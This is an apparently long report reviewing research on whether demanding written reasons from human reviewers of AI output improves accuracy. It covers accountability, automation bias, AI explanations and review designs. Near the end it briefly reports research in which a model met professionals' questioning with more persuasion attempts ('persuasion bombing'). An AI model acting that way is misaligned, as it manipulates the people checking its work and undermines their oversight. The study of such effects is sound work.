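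A second reviewer helps if the two make different mistakes. Suppose a finding needs the approval of two analysts who each include 95% of correct findings and 50% of wrong ones. If their judgements are independent, 90.25% of the correct findings and 25% of the wrong ones get through, and accuracy rises from 94.5% with one analyst to about 97%. If they approve the same wrong findings but reject different correct ones, half of the wrong findings still get through, while the report loses more correct findings and its accuracy falls to about 94.2%.

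People who work under the same conditions often make similar mistakes. Epping and colleagues found that when cancerous cells were rare, a majority vote of seven students missed more of them than a single student did, because most individuals already got these cells wrong. AI reviewers' mistakes can overlap less. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. He did not measure how often the systems objected to correct passages, so his results give *f* but not *s*, and both are needed to calculate how accurate the approved material would be.

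Several of the AI's errors can have the same cause. If it misread one column of an exit survey, ten findings may be wrong for that reason, and the analyst reviewing them will probably catch most of them or none. The average accuracy over many reports might be the same as if the errors were independent, but management would occasionally receive a report that was almost entirely wrong.

Finally, the model gives every wrong finding the same cost. Suppose 10 of 100 findings are wrong, and nine would each do £1,000 of harm while one would do £91,000. The average is still £10,000. If the analyst stops five of the £1,000 errors, *f* is still 0.50, but she prevents only £5,000 of harm. After subtracting £4,500 for the correct findings she lost, the gain before review costs is £500 for the whole batch, not the £45,500 given by the formula. Correct findings also differ in value. The hardest to justify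 are often the ones nobody expected, so the findings she drops may be worth more to the company than those she keeps.

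## Does having to answer for a judgement make it more accurate?

The filter model takes the analyst's two inclusion rates, *s* and *f*, as given. A company that requires reasons hopes to change these rates, because an analyst who knows she will have to defend a finding should examine it more closely and include fewer wrong findings without losing many correct ones. Psychologists were testing this idea long before language models existed. They call this pressure accountability, which *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) defines as the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings and actions to others.

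Their review covers when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. Accountability is most likely to help when people learn about it before they form a view and do not know what their audience thinks. An analyst in that position cannot fit her answer to her audience's view, so she has to think of the objections herself. If she knows that the head of research blames prices, she can just agree with him. If she has already told colleagues that prices are the cause, having to justify herself will mostly make her look for arguments that support that view.

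Offices often fail to meet these conditions. Analysts tend to know what management would like to hear, and if a company waits until the draft is finished to ask for reasons, the analyst has already committed herself to the AI's finding. In an experiment reported in *Do the Right Thing*, account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. The experiment found that accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. A review by Hall (2015) lists other harmful effects that researchers have linked to accountability, including more age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations.

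### Judging the reasoning or the result

A company can judge an analyst by how she reached a finding, which psychologists call process accountability, or by whether the finding turned out to be true, which they call outcome accountability. Requiring a justification imposes process accountability, whereas fining her for every false claim would impose outcome accountability. An analyst who guessed correctly would avoid the fine but fail the justification requirement.

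The chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that favour process accountability, then points out blind spots in that research. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) cites earlier findings that people who must explain their process use more information, but also take irrelevant information into account more often. It also cites a study in which process accountability improved judgements that required weighing several pieces of information, but not judgements made by recalling similar cases.

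Hoffmann and colleagues tested the effect of written reasons directly, without any AI. In their first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate how toxic imaginary bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. The researchers calculated toxicity with a formula that multiplied some features together, so remembering similar bugs worked better than adding up the effect of each feature. In 20 randomly chosen rounds of the 250-round training, one group had to explain their estimate well enough for someone else to reproduce it. Explanations that worked better gave them a better chance of winning a €50 voucher. A second group only stated how much each feature contributed, and a third did neither.

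All three groups learned equally well and were about equally accurate on 15 new bugs afterwards. The results were roughly five and a half times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did. A second experiment used a task in which weighing the features separately was the right approach, so justification should have helped, but it made no difference there either. Its only effect was to lower people's confidence, and this happened only in the rounds where they had to justify their answers.

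Lower confidence without better judgement made the wary analyst drop correct and wrong findings alike. But participants in this experiment explained each estimate after making it, had no source to consult, and saw the correct answer after every training round. That feedback gave all three groups a way to improve, which may have left little for the explanations to add.

### Answering for work done with automation

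*Automation*, Skitka's study for NASA, measured how often people make mistakes with an automated aid when nobody holds them specially accountable. Eighty students monitored gauges and a map in a flight simulation, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid recommended a response that the instruments contradicted, and students followed that recommendation 3.92 times on average.

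They did so although Skitka had told them that the aid could be wrong and the instruments never were. They rated the aid about 82% reliable, when it was actually 94%. So they knew it made mistakes but did not check for them. Still, the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84, because it was usually right.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that accountability could reduce these errors. *Check the box!* (2023) recounts that participants in a flight simulation checked the automation more and made better decisions when the researchers made them responsible beforehand for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. The participants did not have to write down their reasons.

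Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, tested the same approach on airline pilots flying simulated flights in highly automated cockpits. Holding some of the pilots accountable, again without requiring written reasons, had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable did better than those who did not. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also based their conclusions on whether people felt accountable.

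Conscientiousness may lead a pilot both to feel accountable and to check the instruments. If so, making a careless colleague feel accountable might change nothing, and an accountability rule might not work even if people took it to heart. Pilots also answer for their passengers' lives every working day, so an experimenter's instruction may have added very little to their sense of accountability.

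The 2023 experiment in *Check the box!* did make people feel more responsible. Its 93 participants, mostly psychology students, acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants using an AI dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers planted three errors per job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it did not recognise an academic title. Anyone who opened the applicants' profiles could see the errors.

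A control group received only basic instructions. A second group also read that such systems make errors and that they should check all relevant information. A third read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and obliged them to verify the dashboard's ratings. The researchers told this group that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning, but never asked them to explain it.

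| | Control | Warned about errors | Reminded of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices out of five, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of five, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Detailed profile pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |

None of the differences in correct choices was statistically significant. The warning made people open more profile pages for the first job, but the reminder of responsibility did not significantly increase checking for either job. Participants in the third group were nevertheless more likely than the control group to agree that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible. Analysts asked whether the new rule made them more careful might likewise say yes even if they were checking no more than before.

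For the second job, the warned participants significantly increased only their reading of chatbot conversations about the applicants' personalities, which could not reveal the planted errors. They also rated their own decisions more highly than the control group rated theirs (4.26 against 3.72 out of 5), although their choices were no better. People who checked the profiles more tended to choose better, but this may only be because careful people do both. The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the warning, because each group had around 30 people and most were already choosing at least four applicants correctly.

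*Check the box!* describes an earlier flight simulation in which participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify did better than those who were only prompted to verify. Crews of two were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, which suggests that a second reviewer may not protect companies against it.

### A typed reason for every antibiotic

Doctors have had to give written reasons for prescribing antibiotics in everyday practice. Antibiotics rarely help with influenza, acute bronchitis or ordinary colds, but doctors often prescribe them. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, randomly assigned 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to different combinations of three interventions or to none. One was a prompt in the electronic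 record asking clinicians to justify an antibiotic as they prescribed it. According to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Without a ‘Nudge;’ Old Prescribing Habits Die Hard*, the written reason went into the patient's chart unless the clinician cancelled the prescription.

The center says the prompt, a single text box, reduced inappropriate prescribing by 18 percentage points compared with the control group. This overstates the effect, because it also fell in the control group. The systematic review *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* gives the difference between the two falls as 7.0 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1), which is still a useful reduction.

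*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, an earlier pilot of the same interventions, found no significant effect on these prescriptions. The rate fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across the whole trial, but clinicians who had to justify their prescriptions did not improve significantly more than the others. All of the clinicians had completed a course on prescribing, and knowing that researchers were watching may also have lowered the rate. The pilot was too small to rule out a benefit from the justification prompt.

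The prompt's effect did not last. *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (Linder, Meeker and colleagues, 2017) followed the clinicians for a year after the 18-month trial. CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* reports that inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% among those previously required to give reasons, and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control group. The two groups no longer differed significantly. Relative to the control group, the rate had risen by 6.5 percentage points, almost as much as the prompt had originally reduced it.

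Monthly emails comparing clinicians with the best performers had a longer-lasting effect. Clinicians who had received them went from 4.8% to 6.3% and still did significantly better than the control group a year later. Linder and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have noticed quickly when the prompts disappeared, while the comparison may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves as professionals. Eighteen months of writing justifications apparently did not leave clinicians with a habit that lasted once the text box was gone, which counts against the hope that writing reasons preserves expertise.

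The trial also had an unusually simple standard of accuracy. Prescribing an antibiotic was against the guidelines for every diagnosis it counted, so anything that made prescribing more tedious would have improved the result, even if nobody thought harder. In the filter model, the main result measures something like *f* but not *s*, since it does not show whether patients who needed antibiotics still got them. By contrast, if an analyst's AI is right 90% of the time and a text box makes her less willing to include findings of any kind, nine out of ten of the findings she drops will be correct.

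### Physicians with advice from GPT-5.2

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (July 2026), Liu and Wu tested accountability among physicians advised by a recent language model. They recruited 105 licensed physicians through a Chinese online platform and excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 24 in each of four groups. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, five easy and five difficult, adapted from China's medical licensing examination.

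The physicians first read a statement about responsibility. One group read that they bore full responsibility for the diagnosis, and another that they shared it equally with the AI's developers. A third group saw a reminder of responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed, which Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility. The control group was not told how responsibility was divided.

For each case, the physicians made a diagnosis and rated their confidence before seeing GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning. If the two diagnoses matched, they moved on to the next case. If not, they could revise their own, but they never had to write down a justification.

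| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | | 0.150 |
| Full | 59.6% | +0.4 points (−8.9 to +9.8) | 0.193 |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to +0.7) | 0.383 |
| Reminder at disagreement | 71.7% | +12.5 points (+4.3 to +20.7) | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference. This is the most important result for organisations that rely on sign-off, but it is imprecise, and the true effect could be nearly one case in ten in either direction. The physicians also faced no real consequences, unlike lawyers, who can be fined over filings they sign.

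The reminders at disagreement were worth one and a quarter extra correct diagnoses per ten cases. That difference would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for the six possible comparisons between the groups. The physicians' initial diagnoses did not differ significantly between groups, so the improvement probably came from their revisions. A physician's final accuracy equals

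initial accuracy + share of cases changed from wrong to right − share changed from right to wrong.

Physicians who received reminders and those who shared responsibility equally both agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than the control group. The two groups did so at similar rates, but the reminder group ended up 22 points more accurate. If this is not chance, the reminders made physicians better at deciding when to switch, which is what a justification requirement should do. But each group had only 24 people, so the groups' initial accuracy could have differed by several points without Liu and Wu detecting it.

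Liu and Wu think the reminders encouraged closer scrutiny of the AI and may reduce automation bias. But the physicians who received reminders followed the AI more often than the control group did, which suggests another explanation. The paper does not report how often GPT-5.2 was right. If it was right in nine cases out of ten, the physicians would have done best to accept every diagnosis it gave, and the reminders may have helped by making them reconsider their own mistakes. In that case, the experiment shows that reminders can reduce underreliance on AI, but not that they would help a trusting analyst reject a wrong finding.

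The design also could not catch errors that the physician and the AI shared. When both made the same wrong diagnosis, the physician moved on without a reminder. Similarly, if an analyst already believed that price drove customers away and the AI agreed, nobody would ask her about outages.

The analyst needs to know which findings to doubt, and the improvement in confidence is weak evidence that people can tell. The gap of 0.040 almost certainly compares a physician's average confidence with their average accuracy. Someone who is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time has no gap, but cannot tell which answers are wrong.

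It is also unclear which part of the reminder worked. Liu and Wu contrast timely cues with statements that people read beforehand, but they also describe prompts specific to each group that appeared during every case, and they do not give the wording. If the successful prompt included an instruction for physicians to compare the evidence for both diagnoses, that instruction may have mattered more than any mention of responsibility.

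The researchers recorded their plan publicly before collecting data, but registered the study as a clinical trial only afterwards. The journal's editor accepted the late registration because the risk of bias appeared low, but advised readers to assess claims about the main outcomes carefully. The physicians knew which responsibility rules applied to them, and they worked on written exam cases, without the pressure of a clinic. Liu and Wu also warn that reminders may lose their effect as people get used to them. The experiment was small and the effect large, so the result is worth testing again before a hospital relies on it.

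### Why the results differ

None of these experiments required people to write reasons for accepting an AI system's output and then measured how much correct and incorrect output they accepted. Some of the studies involved automation, but those that collected written reasons used neither AI nor other automation.

| Study | Written reasons | What people could check against | Effect of the demand |
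|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick | No | Cockpit instruments | Fewer errors |
| Mosier and colleagues | No | Cockpit instruments | No significant effect |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Yes, in 20 of 250 rounds | Nothing except memory | No change in accuracy |
| *Check the box!* | Announced but never collected | Applicants' profiles | No significant effect |
| Meeker and colleagues | Yes, when prescribing | Prescribing guidelines | Fewer inappropriate prescriptions |
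| Liu and Wu, full responsibility | No | Their own knowledge and the AI's reasoning | No significant effect |
| Liu and Wu, reminder at disagreement | No | Their own knowledge and the AI's reasoning | More correct diagnoses |

Timing may explain part of the pattern. People saw the antibiotic prompt and the reminders at disagreement while they were making a particular decision. The recruiters read a general statement before they started and could have forgotten it by the second job. But timing cannot be the whole explanation. Liu and Wu also prompted the physicians with full responsibility during every case, and these physicians' accuracy hardly differed from the control group's. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made people accountable beforehand, and it worked. Their participants had instruments that could reveal the automation's mistakes, so extra attention was likely to help. The people estimating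 toxicity had no way to use extra effort.

Accountability also adds less when people already feel that someone is judging them. *Check the box!* points out that experiment participants, including those in the control group, generally expect to be evaluated. Experiments may therefore understate the effect of a requirement in an office where nobody has ever asked to see the reasoning. They may also overstate it, because an analyst who has filled in the same box hundreds of times may have learned which phrases are accepted.

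If this explanation is right, a justification requirement should help most with errors that the analyst could easily find but has little reason to look for, such as the fictitious industry study. She knows how to search a publisher's catalogue, and knowing that someone might ask for the study gives her a reason to do it. The requirement should help less with the conclusion about price, which she could not correct by examining the exit survey more carefully.

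A company could test this on its own staff by requiring reasons from a randomly chosen half of its analysts, but it would need more data than most of these experiments had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in *f* from 50% to 40%, it would need about 385 wrong findings in each half, even if every judgement were independent. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, that means 3,850 findings per half. Planting known errors would reduce that total, but someone would have to remove them before the reports go out.

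## What the reviewer sees and does: AI explanations and the design of the check

Language models usually explain their answers, so an analyst who must justify an AI finding can often meet the requirement by rewording the explanation. For example, a model that claims customers leave mainly because of price may add a paragraph about survey percentages and rival tariffs. That paragraph is a weak basis for her reasons because it comes from the same system that may have got the finding wrong. In most of the experiments below, reading the AI's explanation did not help people notice mistakes either. Some other ways of arranging the check look more promising.

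### Error verifiability

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called error verifiability, which is how well an AI's justification helps a reader judge whether its answer is right or wrong.

They first sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right or wrong and whether a reader who sees only the answer judges it correctly. In each group, they then calculate the share of correct verdicts among readers who also see the justification. The measure is the average of the four shares:

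*V* = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄) / 4.

A reader who accepts every answer is right about all the correct ones and wrong about all the incorrect ones. Because *V* weights the two groups equally, that reader scores 0.5, the same as for guessing, however accurate the model is.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether justifications help people judge answers to competition-style maths problems. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a test of mathematics and English each judged eight answers without a justification and eight others with one. Their verdicts were correct 83.6% of the time without the justification and 80.9% with it. The difference is about four verdicts out of 152, far too few to show that justifications do harm, but nothing suggests they helped. These students could often work out the problems themselves. Justifications helped much more when weaker judges, small language models, assessed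 the same answers without reasoning first. The models' accuracy rose from 55.0% to 84.8%. A novice analyst might therefore learn from an explanation that would not help an experienced one.

Zhu and colleagues found that more accurate models did not generally write justifications that were easier to check. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate tended to score among the lowest on *V*. They also followed two small models through their training. One of them, Tulu, improved by as much as 56 percentage points on school arithmetic, while *V* changed little. Tulu's justifications became less useful for catching its errors after a training stage that steers a model towards answers people prefer. Before this stage, readers who saw the justification caught 71.7% of the wrong answers that had looked right on their own, compared with 60.2% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suspect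 that the training made wrong answers read more fluently and removed clues to the errors.

These comparisons used language models as readers because collecting enough human verdicts would have been too expensive. The models' verdicts agreed only moderately with the students'. The pattern across models also has a less worrying possible explanation. A stronger model no longer makes the easy mistakes, so its remaining errors are subtle and would be harder to catch however honest its explanations were. Either way, as the analyst's AI system improves, she will meet fewer errors, and its explanations may give her less help in finding them.

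### What explanations do to reliance

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system, and half of those answers were wrong. The AI's answers had an explanation, links to three real sources, both, or neither. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the acceptance rates, and the final column assumes those rates would stay the same with a more accurate AI.

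| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Right decisions, AI right half the time | Right decisions, AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

In the first row, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got right, such as whether the platypus is the only mammal that does not give birth to live young (echidnas don't either). A wrong answer therefore often confirmed what people already thought.

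Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, as a check should. But an organisation with a very accurate AI system might still prefer explanations if it counts only right decisions. Once the AI is right more than about 75% of the time, showing the explanation alone produces more right decisions than showing the sources alone, because people reject fewer correct answers. However, people also accept the largest share of wrong answers when they see only the explanation. Showing both produces more right decisions than showing the explanation alone, and people accept fewer wrong answers.

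Explanations sometimes revealed errors. For example, the AI answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which is about half. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this, and people accepted those answers less often.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether the persuasiveness of an AI's explanation affects people's decisions. The 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. They saw GPT-4o's prediction either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the AI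 significantly more often when they saw the neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone, while the extremely persuasive explanation seems to have put some people off. Asking an AI system for plain language would therefore not stop its explanations from making people more likely to follow it.

Marusich and colleagues found, in an unplanned analysis, that the extra agreement came at least as much from wrong predictions as from right ones. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. This would explain why the other participants agreed more without becoming more accurate, but it needs to be confirmed in a study designed to test it.

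*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on the same question with people screening real proposals, run by researchers at Harvard, the University of Washington and MIT's Solve programme. In it, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 early-stage innovations. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation to pass or reject, and some also saw its reasons. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were community screeners without that expertise, although press reports describe all 228 as experienced. The researchers had planned for around 400 participants, according to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, so the experiment may be less precise than they wanted.

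The 2025 paper reports that both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without, and that adding reasons brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version as finding that bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. The early draft, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), emphasised that evaluators who engaged more deeply with the AI overrode it more often, especially when they saw its reasons. The two later versions differ on whether explained recommendations are better than no AI, but in both, explained recommendations did no better than bare ones.

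The harm came mainly from rejections. Evaluators were especially likely to follow a recommendation to reject a proposal when it came with reasons, and they turned down more proposals that a panel of experts would have advanced. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the consultancy Okoone, reports that evaluators in both AI groups agreed with the AI about 75% of the time, compared with 54% for people working alone. If that is right, a manager watching only the agreement rate would have seen no difference between the two AI groups. Requiring evaluators to justify the findings they included would not have caught these mistakes either, because they would not have had to give reasons for what they left out.

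An eye-tracking study of nurse scheduling suggests that explanations do not prompt people to check because they take the place of checking. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), experts welcomed the AI's explanations, and some said they would be more willing to act on its advice. The explanations did not significantly change how much advice the experts accepted or how confident they were, but the experts spent more of their attention on the explanation and less on the shift plan they had to judge. Similarly, the analyst has limited time for each finding, so reading the AI's paragraph leaves less time for the survey.

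### Putting the evidence within reach

If explanations draw attention away from the evidence, one remedy is to show the evidence itself. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people given links to sources opened at least one only 22% to 28% of the time, but the sources still reduced overreliance. Forty-five participants wrote that they had gone against the AI when the sources contradicted it, while others took the presence of links as a sign of credibility. Trusting an answer because it has links is dangerous when an AI system invents its references. All the links in this experiment were real and relevant, so it cannot show what happens when people trust a list like the South African one without checking it.

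In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI system's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites. They put two evidence documents behind boxes on the same screen, so participants did not have to follow a link to read them. Almost two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

Participants could use the AI's verdict or choose to do more research. They used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones. Half of the verdicts were wrong, so a report containing only the verdicts they used would have been about 67% correct. They filtered the verdicts much better than the car buyers did, though the tasks differ, and choosing to do more research commits a person to less than declaring the AI wrong.

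Explanations reduced checking here too. Of the participants who saw no real explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw one. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in how often they followed wrong verdicts. Some participants used the explanation as a summary and became suspicious when it didn't match the document beside it. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people have access to the evidence. That may well be true, but every participant had access to it, so the experiment cannot isolate its effect.

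Evidence on a screen also has to be sound. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and participants tried to judge each document's reliability from its style. They gave particular credit to documents with statistics. An analyst who does this would find a fictitious industry study with a precise percentage more convincing than a real one without a percentage.

An incidental observation from the study's preparation may matter more to an organisation than the main result. In the first trial sessions, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true or false and gave them unlimited time. People read the evidence and largely ignored the AI. Since the researchers wanted to study reactions to the AI, they added a time limit and changed the question to whether to use the AI's verdict. People ignored the AI in only a handful of sessions, but the result suggests a small change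 to a company's review form. The form could ask "Why did these customers leave?" instead of "Do you accept this finding?" to direct the analyst to the customers rather than to the AI's output.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A stricter design hides the AI's answer until the analyst has recorded her own. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing step, because it makes people think when they might otherwise just agree. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos brought the idea into research on AI advice in 2021 with *To trust or to think*, whose title claims that such steps can reduce overreliance. Zhu and colleagues, reviewing this work, count forcing steps among the measures that reduce overreliance without making reliance more appropriate, because people reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

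An analyst who answers a question before seeing the AI's answer can use disagreements to help find the AI's errors. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and the analyst, working alone, answers 70 correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 66 questions and are both right on 63 of them. They disagree on the other 34. The AI is right on 27 of these and the analyst on seven, so the disagreements contain seven of the AI's ten errors.

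Her next step determines whether this helps. If she sticks to her own answers, she is right 70 times. If she always defers to the AI, she is right 90 times and has wasted her effort. If she looks up the 34 disputed answers in a reliable source, she can be right 97 times. An organisation that makes people answer first but gives them no way to settle disagreements may be less accurate than the AI alone. The teaching experts who scored videos seldom changed their ratings after seeing the AI's, so people who answer first may well stick to their answers.

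The step cannot reveal the remaining three errors, because the analyst and the AI both make them. Shared errors will be more common if both draw on the same misleading survey.

Having the analyst write down her own answer before she sees the AI's also takes time on every question. This makes little sense for a citation, because she can look up the reference faster than she can form an opinion about whether it exists. It is more useful for a conclusion that no source states outright. If she had to write down why customers left before opening the AI's summary, she might think of the outages, and she would then see the mismatch if the summary was about prices. Her manager could also see from the record what she thought before the AI influenced her.

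### Marking doubtful passages

Software can also highlight the parts of an answer that are most likely to be wrong, with mixed results. Kim and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which some kinds of uncertainty marking helped people rely on AI appropriately and others did not. *To rely or not to rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared highlighting with other measures, including a disclaimer that stayed on the screen. Marusich and colleagues report that the disclaimer tended to improve appropriate reliance, while the alternatives could reduce overreliance but slowed decisions. Zhu and colleagues read the same study less favourably, as another case in which overreliance fell without reliance becoming more appropriate.

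Highlighting helps only if the software can identify what to highlight. The obvious signal to use is the model's own confidence, and Zhu and colleagues tested a similar approach by rewording a model's least confident answers to sound unsure and leaving the rest alone. The best choice was usually to hedge every answer or none, and error verifiability typically rose by less than 0.02. Hedging some intermediate share of the answers should have worked best if confidence tracked errors, so the result suggests that the models' confidence often failed to distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

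Rewriting explanations in simpler or better organised language did not reliably help either, but adding new information did. For maths problems, Zhu and colleagues had a model compare an answer with several alternatives and rewrite the justification to point out where they differed. For factual questions, they had a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones. The second method raised error verifiability by 0.026 to 0.086 for three small models. The gains are modest, and again the readers were language models. A company that already uses the strongest system available may have no stronger one to check it with.

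Highlights can also make unmarked passages look safe. The students in the flight simulation missed events because their aid failed to announce them, and an analyst might similarly skip a fictitious study because it wasn't highlighted. The company could measure this with planted errors. If reviewers catch the marked errors but miss more of the unmarked ones than they did before, the highlights have only changed which errors they miss.

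### Arguments on both sides, and questions

The explanations in most of these experiments gave reasons only for the AI's answer. Warren and colleagues describe a different approach, evaluative AI, which shows the evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. Okoone reports that the MIT Solve researchers also suggest testing screens that give reasons both to accept and to reject a proposal.

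*From Text to Trust* (2025) offers some evidence that this kind of variety can help. In its experiment, an AI model gave people recommendations about a person's income or risk of reoffending. An algorithm chose which of a language model's analyses to show them, and these could support or contradict the recommendation. The study reports more accurate decisions and more appropriate reliance, contrary to the general pattern. A plausible reason is that when an analysis could have disagreed, its agreement is evidence that the recommendation is right. The car buyers' extra verdicts provided no such evidence, since the AI was no more likely to be right when they matched.

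An AI system could instead ask the analyst questions, such as which customers the survey missed or what else changed in the month they left. A question gives her no conclusion to copy, so she has to find an answer. Questions might also make up for the way explanations reduce people's curiosity, whether the AI's answer is right or wrong. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people would have asked a follow-up question about 71% of correct answers that came with neither an explanation nor sources, but only 28% of those with an explanation. For wrong answers, the share fell from 65% to 28%.

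None of the experiments described here tested such questions, and their value would depend on whether the analyst looks for the answers in the survey. If she asks the AI instead, its answers may only make her more certain. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes research in which professionals tried to validate a model's output by questioning it, and the model responded with more attempts to persuade them, which the institute calls persuasion bombing.

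### Who has to write the reasons

None of these designs specifies which decision needs a written reason. The override rules that Green described make it more work to disagree with the AI, while a justification requirement makes it more work to agree.

To see how much this matters, let *r* be the chance, in the analyst's own opinion, that a finding is wrong. Let *c* be what it costs her personally to include a wrong finding, *v* what it costs her to leave out a correct one, and *w* the trouble of writing reasons. Without any rule, she drops a finding when

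*r* > *v* / (*c* + *v*).

If the reviewer has to give reasons only for dropping a finding, the threshold rises to (*v* + *w*) / (*c* + *v*), and if she has to give them only for including one, it falls to (*v* − *w*) / (*c* + *v*). Suppose she values *c* and *v* at £50 each and *w*, the effort of writing reasons, at £20. With no rule, she drops findings that she thinks are more than 50% likely to be wrong. That threshold rises to 70% when she has to justify dropping a finding and falls to 30% when she has to justify including one.

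Under the first rule, she includes a finding in the report that she considers 60% likely to be wrong because she would rather not write the memo. Requiring a supervisor's approval makes *w* larger still. Under the second rule, she drops a finding that is probably correct because she doesn't want to defend it. Either rule moves *s* and *f* in the same direction, so neither can improve her discernment by itself.

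Writing a justification helps with that only if it sends her to the evidence. Once she has opened the survey or searched the publisher's catalogue, *r* is close to 0 or 1, and the exact threshold hardly matters. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes research that supports this. It suggests that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit, and overrely on AI less when the effort is worthwhile. A company can make checking easier by putting the survey file next to the finding, which probably helps more than a longer form.

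There is still a case for requiring people to justify agreeing with the AI. An analyst often bears little of the harm that a wrong finding does to the company, so she accepts too much risk of error, and having to justify what she includes makes her accept less. The case is weaker where ignoring the AI can hurt someone, as when a doctor dismisses a correct warning. A rule that makes disagreeing take more effort may be safer there, provided that the warnings are usually right.

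A company could also demand reasons for both including and rejecting a finding. In the example, the threshold goes back to 50%, and the analyst can no longer save herself work by choosing one answer over the other. However, every finding now takes twenty pounds' worth of her effort. The company also gets a record of why its staff reject AI findings, which would show where the system keeps going wrong. Asking for a short note for rejections and a full justification for inclusions would provide most of that record with less effort.

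Small burdens do not always stop people from disagreeing. In Warren and colleagues' study, participants had to pick one of three reasons when they declined to use the AI's verdict, but did not have to give a reason when they used it. Participants still declined about 45% of the verdicts. They all faced the same requirement, so nobody knows how many more they would have declined without it. Choosing from a list is also much less work than writing a paragraph that a supervisor will read.

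### Reasons written by AI

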